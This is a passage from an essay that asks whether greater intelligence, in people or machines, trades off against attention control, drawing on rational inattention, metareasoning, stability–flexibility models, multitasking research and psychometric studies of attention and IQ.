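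Sotala emphasizes, though, that expertise requires good feedback. Weather forecasters become skilled because they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts are among the professions whose members perform badly despite their experience. Long projects are more like their work than like weather forecasting. By the time a five-year project fails, it's hard to say which of a thousand decisions about priorities was the mistake, and few people or machines get to run the same project twice. A machine might therefore learn to focus very well on short tasks but remain a beginner at long ones. Its attention deficit would come from lack of practice, not from biology or an excess of intelligence.

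### Changing how the mind works

People can do little about most of their mental trade-offs. If a good memory hinders creativity, to use Kaura's hypothetical example, someone who wants to be more creative for an afternoon can't turn their memory down. An artificial system might be able to switch its modules or styles of thinking on and off, which would make many of its trade-offs temporary. The reader who commented on Hoel's essay similarly argues that software is more flexible than hardware, so an AI could rearrange itself to be good at a task for as long as the task takes.

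In the two-trait picture, such a mind could operate at 0.95 for memory in the morning and 0.95 for focus in the afternoon. Over a day, it would do better than any mind fixed at one point on the curve, while staying on the curve itself.

But something has to decide when to switch, keep the overall goal active while the mind is in a mode that is bad at holding goals, and then bring the mind back. These are jobs for attention control, so if that fails in a very intelligent machine, the switching will fail too. Kaura admits that such skills are complex and hard to build but sees no reason to think them implausible. Some of them may not need to be sophisticated. A person who loses track of time can set an alarm, and a machine could be reminded of its goal every few minutes by a simple program that doesn't become more distractible as the machine becomes more intelligent.

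### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second, which gives this debate a measured human ceiling that it mostly lacks. Meister explained the unit to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

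Tasks that don't require moving the fingers give similar results. The record holder at memorizing a shuffled deck of cards looked at it for 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so he took in 226 bits at about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's table includes some higher rates, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for object recognition, but all are tiny next to the roughly one billion bits a second that our senses collect. The limit was even lower in a study closer to attention control, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016). It tested how people's accuracy changed with the uncertainty and exposure time of what they saw, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the processes that select and prioritize information, at 3 to 4 bits a second.

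Researchers dispute what the 10 bits measure. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had already argued that tests of people moving quickly between targets, which Zheng and Meister count among their evidence, systematically underestimate what a body with 640 muscles can express. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) takes the figure to describe task-relevant information and notes that much of behavior's complexity can lie in the body and in lower-level neural control. Zheng and Meister deliberately restrict themselves to tasks, because without a task there is no natural way to say which differences count. A typist, for example, doesn't care whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds. So it's fairest to read the number as a limit on how fast people make choices that matter to their task, not as a measure of everything a brain does.

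Zheng and Meister connect the estimate to our inability to follow more than one train of thought. We can follow only one conversation at a party, which they call "a deplorable bug, not a feature," and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason. They discuss one possible explanation, that the first brains steered animals toward food. An animal is in only one place and can take only one path, and human thought may have inherited that design. A machine would not have inherited it, and Zheng and Meister expect machines to overtake us. They note that programs may play people at the computer game StarCraft only if slowed to a human rate of action.

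However, Zheng and Meister don't think anyone has yet explained what in the brain creates the bottleneck, so we can't be sure that the cause is peculiar to brains. Also, the figure of 10 bits a second measures pace, which is different from keeping to a goal. A mathematician can spend twenty years on one theorem while working no faster than that. A program that wrote English at 1,200 words a minute would score 100 bits a second if we measured it the way we measure typists, but we couldn't tell from that score whether it would still be on the subject an hour later.

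### Causes that are not biological

A machine without slow axons or a birth canal might still lose focus for other reasons, and some machines already have. GPT-4o did well on five mismatched Stroop words but badly on forty, and de Langis, Park and colleagues found models with better working memory than typical people but no matching advantage in attention control. These results show that we can't assume a mind will have no trouble with attention just because it has no body. They don't support the trade-off claim, because they don't show that lapses grow with intelligence.

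Kaura argues that humans don't really have terminal goals, meaning goals we pursue consistently for their own sake. We know what we ought to be working on but often drift into something else. An AI with fixed and consistent goals would probably not drift like this, and Kaura thinks our limitations make it hard to understand how it would behave.

A reader asks in the comments whether the key trade-off is between effective intelligence and consistent goals. Kaura finds the idea interesting and suggests that our wavering motivation may have evolved together with our intelligence, because constantly revising plans is demanding work. But that link would come from our evolutionary history, and intelligence that arose another way might not have it.

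Kaura is probably right that the human case can't establish the reader's trade-off. But in picturing an undistracted AI, Kaura assumes that it already has stable goals. If its builders know how to give it such goals, it will have little trouble staying on task, almost by definition. If they have to train it and hope that stable goals result, its focus will depend on what the training happened to reward, much as ours depends on evolution.

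## Whether every finite mind must ration its attention

Herbert Simon gave the weak claim its best-known form in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), where he argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes his line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A manager who gets 20 emails a day can read them all. If she gets 2,000, she has to decide which to open, even though she reads as fast as before.

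A faster reader would cope better only if the supply of information didn't grow too. For a very capable mind, much of that supply would be the many things it could work out for itself. Suppose a mind wants to find the quickest order in which to run 20 errands by checking every order. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, which would take 77 years at a billion a second. A mind a thousand times faster would finish in a month, but it would need 35 years for 22 errands. Better methods skip most of the orders, which is itself a way of rationing attention.

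This doesn't refute Oberauer's objection that attention need not be a limited resource, but a finite mind must leave most possible thoughts unthought even if it has no supply of attention that can run low.

### What a bit of attention is worth

Economists have a theory of how much attention to pay. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed, a person chooses how much information to take in by maximizing

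expected payoff − λ × (bits taken in)

Here λ is the cost of one bit. If the person has a fixed capacity, λ is what one more bit of capacity would be worth to them.

Imagine a mind that must pick the right answer out of two equally likely ones and earns 1 if it succeeds. To be right with probability q, it needs at least 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains. The best q satisfies

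q / (1 − q) = 2^(1/λ)

If each bit taken in lowers the payoff by 0.5, the best q is 0.8. The mind then takes in 0.28 bits and nets 0.66. It would net only 0.5 by guessing blindly or by taking in a whole bit to be certain. So it does best by looking briefly and getting one question in five wrong. This is not an attention deficit, though an observer might call it careless, because more attention would lower the net payoff.

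If each bit subtracts half as much from the payoff, the best q rises to 0.94 and the net payoff to 0.77. The mind will still make some mistakes as long as each bit subtracts anything. But if greater capability reduces the amount subtracted, a more capable mind makes fewer mistakes while still rationing its attention, so the weak claim doesn't imply the trade-off claim by itself.

### Deciding what to think about

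The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar accounting to thought itself. Their theory, rational metareasoning, treats each thought as an action with a price:

value of a thought = expected payoff of the best choice after it − expected payoff of the best choice without it − its cost

Suppose a builder can accept a safe contract worth 10 or a risky one worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. Without further thought, she should take the safe one. If she could learn what the risky contract is worth by studying the plans for an evening, she would take it half the time and earn 13 on average. That is 3 more than the safe contract, so she should study the plans if she values the evening at less than 3. If the risky contract could be worth at most 9, the evening would be wasted, because nothing she learned could change her decision.

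Working out the value of a thought also takes thought. The builder could spend an hour deciding whether to spend the evening thinking, and ten minutes deciding whether to spend that hour. A mind that insisted on justifying every step would never get started, because each justification would be another step to justify.

Approximate rules stop the regress. Russell and Wefald proposed valuing the next step of thinking as if one had to act immediately afterward. This is quick, but it misses cases where two steps are useful only together. Another approach is to learn from experience which situations call for careful thought. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have used metareasoning to explain how people choose between mental shortcuts. In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (2018), Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues extend the approach to how people learn to control their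 own thinking, and they predict when such learning might lead to failures of self-control. In both people and machines, a learned rule can be wrong in situations unlike those it was learned from.

The regress need not be expensive even if it never stops. If choosing what to think about takes a tenth as long as the thinking, choosing how to choose takes a tenth of that, and so on forever, the total overhead is

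1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

or about 11%. For the trade-off claim to follow, this overhead would have to grow as minds became more capable. That could happen, since a mind that can think of more things has more to sort through. But a mind that can cheaply ignore its extra options can always do at least as well as it did without them. The trade-off claim therefore needs a mind that can't help considering its new ideas, or one that is bad at telling when to stop. Either is possible in a badly designed mind, but neither follows from its being finite.

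### Holding a goal and being ready to drop it

After picking a goal, a mind must still decide how firmly to hold it. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen (2021) use "cognitive stability" for the ability to pursue a task despite distraction and "cognitive flexibility" for the ability to adapt quickly when the task changes. The stability–flexibility dilemma is that more of one tends to mean less of the other. An accountant too absorbed in a tax return to hear her colleagues chatting may also be slow to notice a client walk in with a more urgent problem.

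Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, built a small model of this. It has two units, one for each of two tasks, such as reporting an object's color and reporting its shape. The more active a unit is, the more its task steers the response. On each trial,

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × input))

A unit's input is its own activity on the previous trial, minus the other unit's, plus 1 if its task is the one currently required. A tenth of the previous trial's input also carries over. Because each unit supports itself and suppresses the other, the more active unit tends to stay more active. The gain, g, controls the strength of this tendency.

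Suppose the network has settled on the color task and then has to switch to shape. Working through the equations gives these activities:

| Gain | Settled on color (color / shape) | First trial after the switch (color / shape) | Shape takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.62 | second trial |
| 3 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.47 | third trial |

At the higher gain, shape hardly interferes while color is the task, but color continues to dominate after the task changes. Musslick and Cohen compare the goal to a ball in a well. A deep well protects the ball from knocks but makes it hard to move to the next well.

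Musslick and colleagues ran the model with gains from 0.1 to 3. Higher gain made responses faster and more accurate overall and reduced the effect of the irrelevant feature, but it made performance drop more when the task changed. The gain that gave the highest accuracy fell by about 0.36 as the chance of a task switch between short blocks of trials rose from 10% to 90%. So a mind that often has to change tasks can do better overall by being somewhat distractible.

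The evidence that people work this way is mixed. In *Stability-Flexibility Dilemma in Cognitive Control* (Musslick and Bizyaeva, 2019), people judged either the color or the direction of moving dots. The 27 people whose task changed in 75% of blocks lost less time on each switch than the 31 whose task changed in 25%, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the frequent switchers would be more distracted by the irrelevant feature, but the two groups did not differ significantly in this. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

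Other researchers doubt that stability and flexibility are two ends of one scale. According to a Duke University thesis, *Behavioral and Computational Mechanisms of Independent Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Adaptation*, the two often move in opposite directions, but many findings seem to contradict a single scale. In a dissertation summary, Bartossek reports an inverse relationship across two experiments, in contrast to the results of her earlier study. If people can adjust the two separately, the dilemma is common but need not apply to every mind.

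The model does not represent intelligence, so it supports the trade-off claim only if we also assume that more capable minds switch goals more often, perhaps because they notice more goals worth switching to. The best gain for such a mind would be lower, and it would make more mistakes on whatever it was doing. This supports the trade-off claim better than the argument from optimal switching times, in which a mind left its tasks early but did them no worse.

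It's at least as plausible, though, that a more capable mind should hold its goals more firmly. In the model, the best gain depends on how often the task changes per trial, not per hour. A mind that works a thousand times faster than ours gets through far more trials per hour, so if its goals change at the same times as ours, it will switch less often per trial and its best gain will be higher.

A mind might also vary the gain, keeping it high during a task and lowering it before switching to another. Musslick and Cohen discuss a version of this, called gating, as one solution to the dilemma. They note that it requires extra mechanisms and a way of learning to use them well.

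### Why fast learners may have to do one thing at a time

The dilemma matters only if a mind has to switch between tasks. Musslick and colleagues point out that it often rests on an unstated assumption that tasks cannot run in parallel. Musslick and Cohen give a reason, based on how networks learn, why even a machine with plenty of hardware might not be able to do everything at once.

Two tasks that share nothing directly can still interfere with each other because of a third. For example, a network that can already name the color of a word's ink and read the word aloud might have to learn to press a different button for each word. It can learn this quickly by connecting the buttons to the internal representation of words it built for reading, but that representation is still connected to speech. If the network has to name the ink color and press the button for the word at the same time,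 it must activate both the representation of words and the parts that produce speech. It then starts to read the word aloud, which interferes with naming the color.

The network could instead build a second representation of words, used only for pressing buttons. It could then do both tasks at once, but it would have to learn the new representation from scratch. Musslick and Cohen think cognitive control exists largely to deal with such clashes by allowing only one task at a time. On their view, the limit on multitasking comes from sharing representations, not from a shortage of control.

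Experiments with artificial networks support the trade-off between fast learning and multitasking. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), increasing the overlap between tasks' representations in deep networks sped up learning but worsened multitasking. Some interference remained even with no overlap.

A larger network may not help much either. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) represents each task as a line from an input to an output. It measures multitasking capacity by the largest set of tasks that can run together with no other line connecting one task's input to another's output. This set should shrink as more lines meet at each input or output. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues note in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) that, according to earlier work, modest overlap between tasks can drastically limit how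 many a network can run at once, and that this number depends rather little on the network's size.

Sagiv and colleagues also calculate when sharing is worth its cost. Their imaginary agent faces a series of trials, each requiring n tasks. With separate representations, it can do all n together. With shared ones, it has to do them one after another, and a task loses a fraction C of its reward for each task ahead of it in the queue. If rewards count equally whenever they arrive, the two methods are equally good when

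C = 2 × E[n] × (1 − S_separate / S_shared) / E[n(n − 1)]

E is the average over trials, and each S is the sum over trials of the chance of success at a task for an agent that uses one method throughout. Sharing is better when C is below this value.

In their example, 70% of trials require one task, and the rest require two, three or four equally often. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time after 200 trials of practice with shared representations, but only after 400 with separate ones. Over a life of 1,000 trials, the formula gives C = 0.4, so sharing is better unless each place in the queue subtracts more than 40% of a task's reward. Sagiv and colleagues find that a mild preference for early rewards raises this threshold to about 75%.

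The result depends heavily on how long the agent lives. Over 10,000 trials with no preference for early rewards, the same formula gives about 0.03, because a slow start matters little in a long life. Sagiv and colleagues say the limit exists because "time in life is finite", not because of a fault in the brain or computer.

This work is the best theoretical support for the trade-off claim. It links limits on attention to something that makes minds intelligent, the ability to reuse what they learned in one task for another, and it applies to artificial networks as well as brains. On Musslick and Cohen's account, our single train of thought could be a result of general learning rather than the inheritance from early animals that Zheng and Meister suggested. If so, a machine might have the same limit.

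Getting from this to the trade-off claim requires several more assumptions. Minds would have to become more capable by sharing more between tasks, not by practicing longer or separating tasks they do often. People already do some of this separating. When they have to respond to two things in quick succession, the second response is usually late, but Musslick and Cohen cite studies in which practice at doing both reduced or even removed the delay. The mind would also need to do several things at once within one network.

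The most doubtful assumption is that the need for control would grow faster than the capacity for it, as it must for a mind to become scattered. Sharing makes control more necessary because more tasks can clash, but it doesn't make control worse. A mind can avoid these clashes by doing one thing at a time, which is much of what people mean by focus.

### Dividing the work among copies

Machines can avoid the clash in a way that brains can't. Someone who wants an AI system to name colors and press buttons at the same time can run two copies, each with the same shared representations. Each copy still learns quickly, and because each does only one task, the tasks don't interfere. If one copy learns a skill slowly, its owner can transfer the result to every other copy, so the others don't have to learn it themselves.

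Copies help less when the tasks are parts of one job. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the greatest speed-up that N workers can achieve on a fixed job if a fraction p of it can be divided:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a job takes one copy 100 hours and 95 of those hours can be divided among copies, a thousand copies can do the divisible part in under six minutes. The other five hours take as long as before, so the whole job gets done about 19.6 times as fast. Even a million copies could not do it more than 20 times as fast. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues use this limit, known as Amdahl's law, as a benchmark for teams of language models. The teams they tested generally stayed within the limit.

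A new attention bottleneck would appear in the remaining five hours. That time would probably include deciding what the job is, splitting it up and fitting the results together, since each of these depends on the whole job. If the copies disagree about what the client wants, somebody has to notice and settle the disagreement. These tasks require attention control, and adding copies doesn't make anyone better at them.

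Amdahl's law doesn't account for making each copy faster or more skilled, however. A mind that coordinates twice as fast finishes the five hours of coordination in two and a half. The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law covers the case where more workers take on more work. If coordination still takes 5% of the time on a larger job, and a thousand copies are busy for the other 95%, they do about 950 times as much as one copy could in the same time. Real teams may do worse than either law predicts, because copies have to send each other messages and wait for replies. But this kind of bottleneck limits how much faster a team gets as it grows, and doesn't cause the coordinator to forget the goal.

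If a thousand copies each send the coordinator one page, it could still have too much to read, which is Simon's problem again. According to Garden Patch's notes on his essay, Simon's answer was that the parts of an information system should "listen and think more than they speak". If each coordinator reads ten pages and writes one, 100 coordinators can condense a thousand pages to 100, ten more can condense those to ten, and one at the top can read those ten. No coordinator reads more than ten pages, but the first summary may leave out a crucial detail. The system rations its attention in stages, and how well it does so depends on how well the coordinators at each stage judge what matters.

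### How to test whether control keeps up

Theory supports the weak claim, because no finite mind, or team of copies, can think about everything. The trade-off and strong claims also require that the demand for attention control eventually outgrows the supply. Theory neither rules this out nor makes it likely, so it has to be tested empirically.

Musslick and Cohen describe two suitable measures. The distraction cost is how much worse someone performs when an irrelevant feature points to the wrong answer than when it points to the right one, as in the Stroop task. The switch cost is how much worse they perform just after switching tasks than when repeating one. The test would measure both in a series of increasingly capable minds, using tasks that all of them do equally well without distractions or switches.

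Both measurements should come from the same minds. If more capable minds lose more performance to distraction but less to switching tasks, they may just hold their goals more loosely, which could suit their work. If they lose more to both, they are losing control of their attention, as the trade-off claim predicts. If they lose less to both, their control is growing faster than the demands on it, at least across the range of minds tested.

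## Whether more intelligent people are worse at paying attention

Psychologists can roughly test the trade-off claim by comparing people who differ in intelligence. If the claim held within the human range, people who reason well would tend to have worse attention control. Many researchers have found that they tend to have better control, while others have found no link. The two groups disagree about whether anyone knows how to measure attention control.

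### The evidence that they go together

Much of the evidence for a positive link comes from Randall Engle's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One of its standard tests is the antisaccade task, in which an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and a letter then appears on the other for a tenth of a second. To see the letter, people have to resist looking at the asterisk. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) call this "devilishly difficult", because evolution has primed us to look at things that move. The task requires little memory, yet people who do well at it tend to have better working memory.

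In *Nature and measurement of attention control*, Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) gave three new 90-second attention tests to about 350 people online and 327 in the laboratory. In one of them, Stroop Squared, people see a color word in colored letters and pick which of two more color words names the color of those letters. They gain a point for each right answer and lose one for each wrong answer. The same people took tests of working memory and fluid intelligence, including Raven's matrices, in which they find the missing piece of a pattern.

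Any single test is a noisy measure, so Burgoyne and colleagues estimated what the tests of each ability had in common and correlated those estimates. On the new tests, attention control correlated with fluid intelligence at .81 online and .71 in the laboratory, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It correlated with working memory at .49 online and .52 in the laboratory. Raw scores were more weakly correlated, as expected given the noise. For example, Stroop Squared correlated with Raven's matrices at .44 online and .32 in the laboratory.

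Engle's group thinks attention control largely explains why working memory and intelligence are correlated. The correlation is well established, and *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites a meta-analysis that found an average of .48. Burgoyne and Engle say it "all but disappears" after accounting for attention control. But in the 2023 results, accounting for the new tests lowered the correlation from .63 to .40 online and from .53 to .28 in the laboratory, so something else must also connect working memory and intelligence.

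The new tests also accounted for 75% of the variation in people's ability to multitask. In one multitasking test, people had to search their memory, do arithmetic, watch a display and listen for sounds, all in the same five-minute blocks. *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks* (Draheim, Pak and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which attention control predicted behavior better than working memory did. But doing four tasks at once for a few minutes is very different from writing a book, and we can't tell from any of these tests who would still be working on one after two years.

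### The evidence that they don't

Executive functions are the processes that control thought and action. In *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*, Friedman, Miyake and colleagues (2006) studied three of them in young adults. Updating replaces old information in working memory with new, inhibiting suppresses an automatic response, and shifting switches from one task to another. Friedman and colleagues found that updating was closely related to intelligence. After they allowed for the overlap between the three functions, the links between intelligence and the other two were small and not statistically significant.

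Inhibiting is the one that most resembles resisting distraction, so this result is awkward for Engle's group. Even the result for updating may have more to do with memory than control. *Individual differences in updating are not related to reasoning ability and working memory capacity* (Frischkorn, 2020) reanalyzed data from 111 people and separated updating from holding information in mind. Updating itself explained only 15% of the differences in scores on updating tasks and did not correlate with reasoning, whereas holding information in mind did.

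Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, similarly found that among 270 people, working memory was very strongly linked to fluid intelligence but only negligibly to two tests of resolving conflict. One was the flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol and ignore the symbols on either side.

In *Is executive control related to working memory capacity and fluid intelligence?*, Rey-Mermet, Gade and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough test on the skeptical side. They gave 181 students at Swiss universities seven tests of executive control, five of reasoning and four of working memory. Scores on the control tests barely correlated with one another, so the researchers could not extract a common ability from them. They discarded one control test as too unreliable, and none of the remaining six predicted reasoning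 or working memory. Reasoning and working memory correlated with each other at .77.

University students vary less in ability than the general public, which tends to shrink correlations. But that can't be the main explanation here, because the same students showed a strong link between reasoning and working memory.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

Researchers usually score a Stroop or flanker test by subtracting a person's average response time on easy trials, where for example the word and the ink colour match, from their average on hard trials, where the two conflict. Rey-Mermet and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. A fast person might take 400 milliseconds on easy trials and 600 on hard ones, and a slow person 600 and 900. Both take 50% longer on the hard trials, but the fast person scores 200 and the slow person 300. The slow person therefore seems to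 have worse control when they may only be slower at everything.

Quick people also tend to do well on intelligence tests, so this kind of scoring can make control and intelligence appear linked because of speed alone. To prevent this, Rey-Mermet and colleagues gave each student a personal time limit, set so that the student would get about 75% of neutral trials right. They then counted how many more errors the student made on conflicting trials than on matching ones. With the effect of speed mostly removed, the link with intelligence disappeared.

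Burgoyne and colleagues object to subtraction for a different reason. Nearly everyone slows down by a fairly similar amount when the word and the ink color conflict, so much of the difference between two people's scores is chance. The Stroop task is therefore excellent for showing that the effect exists but poor at telling people apart. On this view, Friedman and the skeptics found weak links because chance variation hid the real correlations.

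The new tests avoid subtraction and give much more consistent scores, but speed affects those scores again, because someone who responds quickly gets through more items in 90 seconds. In the laboratory, the new measure of attention control correlated with processing speed at .76, slightly more than with fluid intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues also compared items that demanded more control with items that demanded less, and found no clear sign that the more demanding items had stronger links with other abilities. If control were what connected these tests to intelligence, one would expect those items to have the stronger links.

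Speed probably doesn't fully explain the link between attention and intelligence either. Burgoyne and colleagues also used three older tests that score people on accuracy, including the antisaccade task. Scores on these tests still correlated with fluid intelligence at .76 online and .61 in the laboratory. A skeptic could answer that the antisaccade task still rewards fast eye movements, because the letter is visible for only a tenth of a second.

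Rey-Mermet and colleagues admit that they have no positive evidence that their own tests measure control. Burgoyne and colleagues tried a flanker test with an adjustable deadline, and it correlated with almost nothing. Either a deadline removes the effect of speed, which had inflated earlier results, or it makes the test a worse measure of control.

The dispute has continued. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* asks in its subtitle whether psychologists should stop using the flanker task and two similar ones. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a psychometric construct* reports that better statistics did not fix the problems with the usual tests. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* describes the debate as still active and notes the counterargument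 that attention control involves more than resolving conflicts.

The two sides disagree over whether the correlation with intelligence is strongly positive or close to zero. Neither argues for a strong negative correlation, so the trade-off claim gets little support whichever side is right.

Shifting between tasks comes closest to being an exception. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* reports results from 924 young people who took Raven's matrices. Intelligence correlated at .32 with what all the executive functions shared, and at −.07 with what was specific to shifting. An earlier study by Friedman's group found −.24 for the second correlation. So more intelligent people may be slightly worse at changing tasks than their general control would predict. That fits the stability–flexibility dilemma, in which a mind that holds its goals firmly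 is slower to drop them. But it would mean that intelligent people are a little too hard to divert, whereas the trade-off claim implies that they are too easy to divert. The link is also small, since a correlation of −.07 accounts for about half a percent of the variation, and one of −.24 for about 6%.

### Where absent-minded professors come from

Most people can think of someone brilliant who loses their keys every day. This can be true even if intelligence does no harm to attention, because two abilities can go together on average while many people are still good at one and bad at the other.

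Suppose intelligence and attention control both follow a bell curve. We can then use the correlation to estimate the average attention control of people with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, and how many of them fall below the general average for attention control. This is only an illustration, since the studies used different tests.

| Correlation | Reported by | Average attention control, in standard deviations above the mean | Share with below-average attention control |
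|---|---|---|---|
| .81 | Burgoyne and colleagues, online | 1.62 | 0.3% |
| .71 | Burgoyne and colleagues, laboratory | 1.42 | 2% |
| .32 | *A cognitive neurogenetic approach* | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0 | Roughly the skeptics' view | 0 | 50% |

Even if a correlation of .32 means that more intelligent people tend to control their attention better, a quarter of this very able group would still be worse at it than the average person. In a university department of forty such people, that would be about ten, and their colleagues would tell stories about their lapses.

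In every row, the group's attention control is less exceptional than its intelligence. A gap like this appears whenever two abilities correlate imperfectly, so it isn't evidence that higher intelligence impairs attention. For the same reason, people with exceptional attention control are, on average, less exceptional in intelligence.

### ADHD and intelligence test scores

In a 2004 meta-analysis of many earlier studies, Frazier and colleagues found that people with ADHD scored lower on IQ tests, on average, than people without the diagnosis. If high intelligence caused inattention, we might expect people with ADHD to score above average.

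Inattention can lower a child's IQ score, because the test takes sustained effort and a child whose attention drifts will lose points on problems they could have solved. Lower average scores among people with ADHD therefore don't show that low intelligence causes it. Diagnosis may also miss some very bright children, because those who can pass an exam after listening to half the lesson may not have enough trouble to be diagnosed. If so, the true gap in intelligence between people with and without ADHD is smaller than the gap between diagnosed and undiagnosed people, but it would take a great many missed cases to reverse the gap.

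Genetic studies also suggest that more intelligent people are not worse at paying attention. Demontis and colleagues (2023) found that genetic variants associated with ADHD tend to go with lower cognitive performance. *Strong genetic overlap between executive functions and intelligence*, a study of 811 twins aged 7 to 15, found that a general factor of executive function accounted for a substantial part of the differences in intelligence, mainly through shared genetic influences.

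We can't tell from a genetic correlation what causes what. A variant might affect brain development and so influence both attention and reasoning. Or it might affect attention first, so that the child learns less and later scores lower. Parents also pass on their genes and create the home their children grow up in, so some of the apparent effect of a child's genes may come from the parents' behavior. In any of these cases, we wouldn't know what would happen to a person's attention if only their intelligence rose. But anyone who claims there is a trade-off would still have to explain why genes that seem to help with attention tend to help with intelligence too.

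### What a survey of Mensa members can show

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Karpinski and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, and reported more disorders among them than in the general population. Williams and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, and did not find it.

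How people come to join Mensa could explain the difference. Suppose that 20,000 people are clever enough to join, and that some disorder affects 5% of everyone, whatever their intelligence, so 1,000 of the 20,000 have it. Psychologists often give an intelligence test when they assess a child who is struggling at school, so people with the disorder are more likely to know that they qualify. They may also be keener to find company. If 10% of the qualifiers with the disorder join, but only 5% of the others do, Mensa gains 100 members with the disorder and 950 without it. The rate among members is then 9.5%, almost double that of the population, although intelligence has no effect on the disorder.

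The survey itself can make this worse. If 40% of the members with the disorder answer a questionnaire about disorders and only 20% of the rest do, the researchers receive 40 replies from the first group and 190 from the second, and the measured rate rises to 17%. These numbers are invented but plausible, and researchers can't detect the problem by surveying members alone.

UK Biobank is also biased, because people who volunteer for a long health study tend to be healthier than people who don't. But its more and less intelligent participants all volunteered for the same study, and researchers could identify the intelligent ones by their test scores instead of by whether they had joined a club, so the comparison is much fairer. It is less informative about ADHD, because most participants were middle-aged or older when they joined and had grown up when doctors rarely diagnosed it.

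### Drugs that help some people more than others

Hills and Hertwig's evolutionary argument rests partly on drug studies. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and asked them to find a word that links three others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Low scorers improved on the drug and high scorers got worse.

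This pattern can appear even when a drug does nothing, so it doesn't necessarily mean that able people are already at a peak from which any change would make them worse. Suppose everyone taking a test has the same skill and would average 50 over many attempts, but luck moves any single score up or down by 10. People who score 60 without the drug will average 50 when they take it, so the drug will seem to have harmed them, and it will seem to have helped those who scored 40. Sorting people by a separate measure such as IQ avoids this problem, but people who get almost everything right on an easy test still have no room to improve.

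If the pattern is real, it still counts against the trade-off claim more than for it. If intelligent people lacked focus, they should gain the most from a drug that improves it, so their small gains suggest they already had enough. When a drug does harm them, the harm comes from the drug rather than from their intelligence. Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* imagines a student who takes a pill to study, gets up for a drink of water and spends the next two days replacing the pipes under the kitchen sink. He can focus, but on the wrong task, and he was just as intelligent before he took the pill.

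Hills told Scientific American that the long rise in average IQ scores supports his view, because most of the gains are in the lower half of the population and "the smarter folks do not appear to be getting smarter." That pattern would fit a natural ceiling on intelligence, but it would also fit a century in which schooling and decent food reached people who had gone without. Either way, it is evidence about how intelligence has changed and doesn't show what has happened to attention.

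### Remarkable memories and savants

The same article lists as a drawback that people with a large working memory may fail to hear their own name in the chatter of a party. This could be a drawback if somebody is shouting a warning, but staying that focused on one conversation takes excellent selective attention. The trade-off claim predicts that other voices would easily distract these people.

Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria called S., was the man with the seemingly limitless memory in Hills and Hertwig's argument. He told Luria that he had trouble remembering faces because they were always changing. Most of us pick out a few features of a face and ignore the rest, but S. saw every new expression as a different pattern. Of all the human cases, his looks most like an attention deficit caused by taking in too much, because he couldn't tell which details mattered.

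But S. had too much memory for detail, which is only one part of intelligence. Much of reasoning consists of seeing that two different things are alike in the way that matters, and S. found this hard with faces. His case suggests that one extreme trait can interfere with others. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show whether his memory caused the trouble or an unusual way of perceiving caused both.

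A savant might be able to name the weekday of any date in history but be unable to live alone. We call people savants only if they have both a gift and a disability, so savants alone can't show whether the two tend to go together. Someone who could do the same with dates and also ran a successful business would just be considered good with dates.

Some researchers report bringing out savant-like skills in healthy people by briefly suppressing part of the brain with magnetic pulses. If this works reliably, it would show that losing one ability can release another, perhaps because the brain stops summarizing what it sees and leaves the raw detail available. That would be a trade-off between two ways of processing information, but nobody has raised a person's general intelligence by switching off part of their cortex.

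### Creative people who filter less

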